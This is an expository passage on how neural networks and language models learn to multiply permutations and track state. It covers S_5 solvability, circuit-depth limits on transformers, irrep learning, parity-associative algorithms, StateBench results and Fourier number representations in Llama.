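### Parity, and why S_5 stops there

A long product of permutations is odd exactly when an odd number of its factors are odd, so counting the odd factors modulo 2 gives its parity, whatever their order. The parity determines which coset of A_5 contains the product, which is the same information that the sign neurons compute for two factors.

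In S_3, parity and one more count determine the product. Let r be the cycle (1 2 3) and s the swap (1 2). Every element is r^a or r^a s, with a equal to 0, 1 or 2, and moving an s past an r inverts the r, because sr = r⁻¹s. The exponent of r in a product is therefore the sum of the exponents a modulo 3, with a minus sign on each one that has an odd number of s's to its left. For example, (1 2)(1 3)(2 3) is s · rs · r²s. The exponents sum to −1 + 2 = 1 and the three s's reduce to one, so the product is rs, which is (1 3).

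Breaking down S_4 takes a few more steps of this kind. Its normal subgroup V, which consists of the identity and the three double swaps, is commutative, and the quotient of S_4 by V is a copy of S_3. A group is solvable if it breaks down into commutative pieces through a chain of subgroups, each normal in the next.

S_5 is not solvable because its subgroup of even permutations, A_5, is not commutative and has no normal subgroups except the identity and itself. A normal subgroup of A_5 must contain all or none of each conjugacy class, and these classes have 1, 12, 12, 15 and 20 elements. It must also contain the identity, which is the class of size 1, and its size must divide 60, the size of A_5. The only sums of class sizes that meet both conditions are 1 and 60.

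Cosets of other subgroups still help if the network works through the sequence in order. For example, the current position of ball 5 and the next permutation are enough to determine the ball's next position. The difficulty arises when one part of the network handles the first fifty permutations and another handles the last fifty. The first part need only pass on the position of ball 5, but the second has to compute where the last fifty permutations together send each of the five positions, because ball 5 could start in any of them.

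### What a fixed number of layers can do

Complexity theory describes the difference between S_4 and S_5 in terms of the depth of logic circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when they may use gates that check whether at least a given number of inputs are 1. In the class NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) states that the word problem of every solvable group, such as S_4, is in TC⁰, while that of every non-solvable group, such as S_5, is complete for NC¹, which Barrington proved in 1989. Completeness means that very simple circuits can translate any problem in NC¹ into this word problem, so the word problem of S_5 is as hard as any problem in the class.

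Transformers with a fixed number of layers compute only functions in TC⁰, provided that their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe, but nobody has proved, that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If they are, no such transformer can solve the S_5 word problem at every length. Merrill and colleagues proved the same limit for common state-space models, which process a sequence by updating a running state, as recurrent networks do.

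This limit leaves room for a good deal of practical success. It concerns sequences of unlimited length and answers given in a single pass. A model that writes down the running product after each element needs only one ordinary group multiplication per step. And for sequences up to a given length, enough layers will do. Because multiplication is associative, a network can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes three rounds for eight elements and ten for 1,024. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this idea into a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for sequences of length n. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for about 64 elements, and 80 layers for about 262,000. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up.)

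Trained networks only partly match the theory. Merrill and colleagues compared three groups with 60 elements each: A_5, addition modulo 60, and a non-commutative but solvable group built from A_4 and addition modulo 5. The training data included all 3,600 products of two elements, so any difficulty had to come from the longer products. A one-layer recurrent network learned all three groups at every length tested. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on A_5, as the theory predicts, but they also needed more on the solvable group, for which circuits of fixed depth exist. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) constructs transformers that handle solvable problems at a depth independent of sequence length, though their width depends on it. Either the standard architecture cannot express such a shortcut or training has trouble finding it.

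For A_5, Merrill and Sabharwal measured how much depth helps. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences and recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%, keeping the best run for each size. Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four layers per doubling in their construction. On the fitted line, going from 6 to 24 layers extends the length from about 23 elements to about 310. Increasing width helped less. At six layers, an eightfold increase extended the length from about 9 elements to about 30. Since these are the best runs, a typical network of the same size may handle only shorter sequences.

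### Irreps in long products

Marchetti and colleagues extend the theory of irreps to products of k elements. Their basic network has one hidden layer whose activation is a polynomial of degree k, so a neuron can multiply k numbers, just as a squaring neuron can multiply two. The network receives each group element as a rearranged copy of one fixed list of numbers, x. The usual one-hot encoding is the special case in which x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

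They prove that, if the weights start close to zero, neurons become active in groups, and each new group aligns with a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate). The next irrep is the one, among those not yet learned, with the largest value of

‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C d)^((k−1)/2).

Here x̂(ρ) is the Fourier transform of x at ρ, its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, d is the dimension of ρ, and C is 1 for real irreps and 2 for others. The proof also assumes that neurons that have aligned with an irrep stay aligned while the loss falls.

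If each element is encoded as a list with a single 1, the norms of the nontrivial irreps are all equal, so the irreps with the lowest dimension come first. In S_5 with k factors, the value for the sign irrep is 2^(k−1) times that for the standard irrep. This ratio is 2 for two factors and 32 for six. Marchetti and colleagues conclude that their theory establishes a form of strong universality and explains why Chughtai and colleagues, working with two factors, had trouble detecting it.

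The prediction agrees with one regularity in those earlier networks, which always learned the sign irrep first. But for this encoding, the theory does not determine which of two real irreps of equal dimension is learned first, because their values tie and the proof excludes ties. It therefore does not answer the old question of why the standard irrep is more common than the sign-standard one. The theory also describes networks that eventually learn every irrep, whereas the trained S_5 networks usually stopped after two.

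A single hidden layer becomes very expensive as k grows. To isolate the product of k numbers from k-th powers of their sums, one has to add up such powers over all choices of plus and minus signs:

k! · 2^k · z₁z₂…z_k = Σ (ε₁ε₂…ε_k) · (ε₁z₁ + … + ε_k z_k)^k, summed over all signs εᵢ = ±1.

For two numbers this reduces to 4z₁z₂ = (z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)². The sum has 2^k terms, and Marchetti and colleagues prove that no construction avoids exponential growth in general. With a pure k-th power as the activation, addition modulo 113 needs at most (k+1) · 2^(k−1) · 56 neurons, or 336 for two numbers and 315,392 for ten. For S_5, their general formula gives 7,140 neurons for two permutations and about 5 × 10¹² for ten. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups, the width at which networks learned the task perfectly grew roughly as the formula predicts, and somewhat narrower networks often found good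 partial solutions.

Deeper networks avoid this exponential growth. A recurrent network can apply the same two-factor network k − 1 times, and a deep MLP can arrange copies of it in a tree with log₂ k layers. In both constructions, each irrep is multiplied only with itself, so the hidden-to-hidden weights split into one block per irrep. The weights are written by hand, and no one has proved that training finds them. Marchetti and colleagues saw roughly this block structure in recurrent networks trained to add pairs of numbers coordinate by coordinate, but that group is commutative, so its blocks involve no true matrix products.

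### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines how trained transformers compute products of permutations. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models, some already trained on text and others starting from random weights, on sequences of 100 permutations from S_3 or S_5. After each permutation, the model had to output the product so far. The researchers considered four possible algorithms and worked out what signs each would leave inside the model. They found no sign that any model multiplied one permutation per layer or computed the full product in a fixed number of layers. Every model that learned the task showed signs of one of the other two algorithms.

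- In the associative algorithm, each layer doubles the stretch of the sequence that a position covers. After layer l, a position holds the product of the last 2^l permutations, so seven layers cover 100.
- In the parity-associative algorithm, early layers compute the parity of every product at once. The later layers find the rest of the answer by the same doubling method.

To tell the associative and parity-associative models apart, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer's activations to predict either the product or its parity. In all models, the probes' accuracy on products rose roughly exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative models, probes could predict parity from early layers, and some early attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations, as they would need to in order to count them. In the associative models, probes could predict parity only from the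 last layer or not at all.

Activations that contained only the standard irrep would give this result, because a linear probe cannot read parity from that irrep's matrices. Associative models may therefore store products in a form that lacks the sign irrep, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

Li and colleagues used patching to check which activations affect the answer. They ran a model on a sequence with its first permutation replaced, then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at one layer. In an associative model, the stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially from layer to layer, as the doubling method predicts. In a parity-associative model, restoring a stretch of intermediate length could recover everything except the parity, so the model answered with a permutation of the wrong parity. This is good causal evidence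 that the model carries the parity separately from the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues call such patterns necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm, and they do not explain how the later layers combine the non-parity parts of two products.

In parity-associative models trained on S_3, the six products form a triangular prism in the activations. One direction separates even from odd permutations, and the perpendicular plane has three clusters, each with one even and one odd permutation. The clusters are cosets of a two-element subgroup, but any such pairing would be. There are six ways to pair the three even elements of S_3 with the three odd ones, and the left and right cosets of the three two-element subgroups account for all six. The prism therefore shows an answer assembled from two coset memberships, but the pairing is not evidence that the model is biased toward cosets.

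The algorithm a model uses affects its accuracy on longer sequences. Associative models generally stayed accurate at greater lengths than the others. In parity-associative models, the parity remained correct at lengths where the full product was wrong. During training, these models learned parity for all 100 positions first and the full product later, while associative models improved on both together.

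The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those without this pretraining tended to learn the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two. Li and colleagues also found that training on parity alone beforehand produced parity-associative models, even from pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm. An easy partial answer can thus lead a model to learn a less robust algorithm.

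### State tracking in large models

The same difficulty appears in models not trained specifically on permutations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which tests whether models can track the values of several variables through up to 64,000 assignments. In the easier versions, an assignment sets a variable to a fixed value. In a harder version, it adds to the variable's current value modulo some number, an operation whose group is solvable. In the hardest version, assignments also swap variables.

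Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained directly on 8 to 256 assignments, did not fully learn the version with swaps even at those lengths. Two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters performed at chance on it at every length. The recent commercial models Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the easier versions, but their accuracy on both harder ones fell to chance as inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

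The theorem about S_5 cannot by itself explain this drop, because the drop also occurs on the solvable version. What an architecture can express does not by itself determine how its trained models perform on longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) makes the same point from experiments in which transformers learned some problems outside the classes that theory assigns to them.

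### Learning a group table from its context

In all these tasks, each symbol keeps its meaning throughout training, so a network can store information about an element in that element's embedding. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removes this possibility by reassigning the symbols to group elements in every sequence. Its four-layer transformer reads sequences of 200 products written with 16 symbols. The products come from cyclic groups of 3 to 10 elements and dihedral groups of 6 to 10. A symbol that stands for the identity in one sequence may stand for a reflection in the next, so the network has to infer the multiplication table from the earlier products in the sequence.

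The model learned to do this almost perfectly, even for products that appeared nowhere else in the sequence in either order, and for groups of order 8 that were absent from training. But Todd and colleagues found none of the waves that networks with fixed symbols learn. They identified three methods the model uses besides copying a product it has already seen.

1. To find xy, the network copies the answer to yx.
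2. If one factor is the identity, it answers with the other factor.
3. It collects the symbols that belong to the same group and rules out those that already appear as an answer in the same row or column of the table.

For example, if a group has three elements p, q and r, and the context shows that pp = q and pq = r, then pr must be p, because no row of a group's multiplication table repeats an element.

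Several of the tests are causal. Todd and colleagues took the output of one last-layer attention head from a sequence where the answer could be copied and inserted it into a sequence where copying was impossible. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, compared with at most 0.08 for any other head. The same head copies yx as the answer to xy even in dihedral groups, where the two may differ, so it uses a shortcut rather than a rule of the group. For elimination, they found a 16-dimensional part of the activations that holds the set of possible symbols. Replacing it with the version from another sequence changed the answer as predicted in 99.8% of cases.

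To see how much these methods could explain, Todd and colleagues wrote them as programs and ran them on sequences where copying was impossible. Averaged over sequences of different lengths, recognising the identity solved 28.7% of cases, elimination another 39.1%, and a fourth method, chaining known products through associativity, another 16.9%. The network solved 87.3%. The percentages for the methods don't establish which one the network used in each case. The network was about 60% accurate on cases that only chaining could solve.

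The elimination rule holds for any table in which each row and column contains every element once, whether or not the table belongs to a group. Associativity distinguishes group tables from the rest, and the network learned it last and least well. So the task of multiplying in a group does not by itself lead a network to learn irreps. The networks in earlier sections learned them, but in their tasks every symbol also had one fixed meaning.

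### Last digits and circles in pretrained models

Pretrained language models also receive numbers as fixed symbols, and many of them can add. The integers form an infinite group under addition, and the multiples of ten are a subgroup. Non-negative integers are in the same coset of this subgroup when they have the same last digit, as 7, 17 and 27 do. Last digits add modulo 10, so the last digit of 47 + 38 is 5 whatever the tens digits are. A wave with period 10, such as cos(2πa/10), is constant on each of these cosets. Waves with periods 2 and 5 are constant on the larger cosets of the even numbers and of the multiples of five, respectively. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders modulo 2 and 5 together determine the last digit.

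To identify a sum, a network needs its approximate size as well as its last digit. If 47 + 38 ends in 5 and lies between 80 and 89, it must be 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe the number representations in language models as helices, which hold both kinds of information. Position along the axis gives a number's size, and position around the circle gives its remainder. Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers traced last-digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

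*Convergent Evolution* (2026) cites Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Kantamneni and Tegmark for the finding that the number embeddings of pretrained models break into Fourier components. It cautions that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model reads, determines whether Fourier structure appears. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation varies with the optimiser. The paper also cautions that similar representations of numbers can function in fundamentally different ways in different models. A Fourier decomposition of an embedding is therefore only correlational evidence, as it was for modular addition.

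*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides causal evidence from Llama, a family of language models made by Meta. The study trained probes for waves with various periods on ordinary addition problems, then applied them to questions about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. At layer 18, the probes found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in all the tasks. When the activations along these circles were changed to encode a different number, the model's answer shifted towards that number, including on tasks the probes had not been trained on.

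This transfer makes it unlikely that the probes picked up patterns the model doesn't use. It shows that the later layers use the circles, but not which operations combine two numbers into their sum. The circles with periods 5 and 10 don't match the cyclic group of the twelve months, because neither number divides 12. According to the study, Llama adds in base ten and uses the result to answer the cyclic question. The waves therefore reflect decimal notation and a skill learned elsewhere. Nothing in the training of a small network on addition modulo 12 alone would favor base ten.

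As in modular addition, these findings cannot decide between cosets and irreps, because the same waves fit both descriptions.

### What carries over

Two features of the small networks also appear in larger ones, and causal experiments support both findings. Llama's answers depend on periodic representations of numbers, and the models of Li and colleagues assemble a permutation from its parity and a separately computed remainder. No similar experiment has confirmed a counterpart to the S_5 coset neurons in a model trained on text. The permutation models are the closest comparison, but tests on them identified the order in which the models combine products, not how neurons multiply two permutations.

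The methods of proof carry over less well than the structures. A researcher could still run all million sums of two numbers below 1,000 through a language model, but each sum can appear in endless phrasings and contexts. StateBench presents the same underlying sequences in six formats. Small pretrained models that were nearly perfect on the easiest version in one format were close to chance when that version was presented as operations on spreadsheet cells. Accuracy on a complete table of problems in one format would therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy in another.

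Researchers can also know the right answers without knowing all the possible methods. For S_5, a program can try every candidate structure, but in Llama, a search limited to the group of the months would have missed the circles with periods 5 and 10. Researchers can still use mathematics as a check where no table exists. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) trains small transformers to rewrite words in an infinite group into a standard form, a task with a known algorithm. The trained model's solution suggested two results that do not follow immediately from that algorithm, and the researchers proved them without the model's help.

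Finally, a network trained on one table uses its neurons only for that table, so removing a neuron shows what it contributes to that task. In a network that performs several tasks, the effect of a removal is ambiguous. In the transformer of Todd and colleagues, the attention head that copies known answers also lowers the score of the identity element when the question contains it. Removing this head would damage both functions, and the drop in accuracy alone would not show that they are different.
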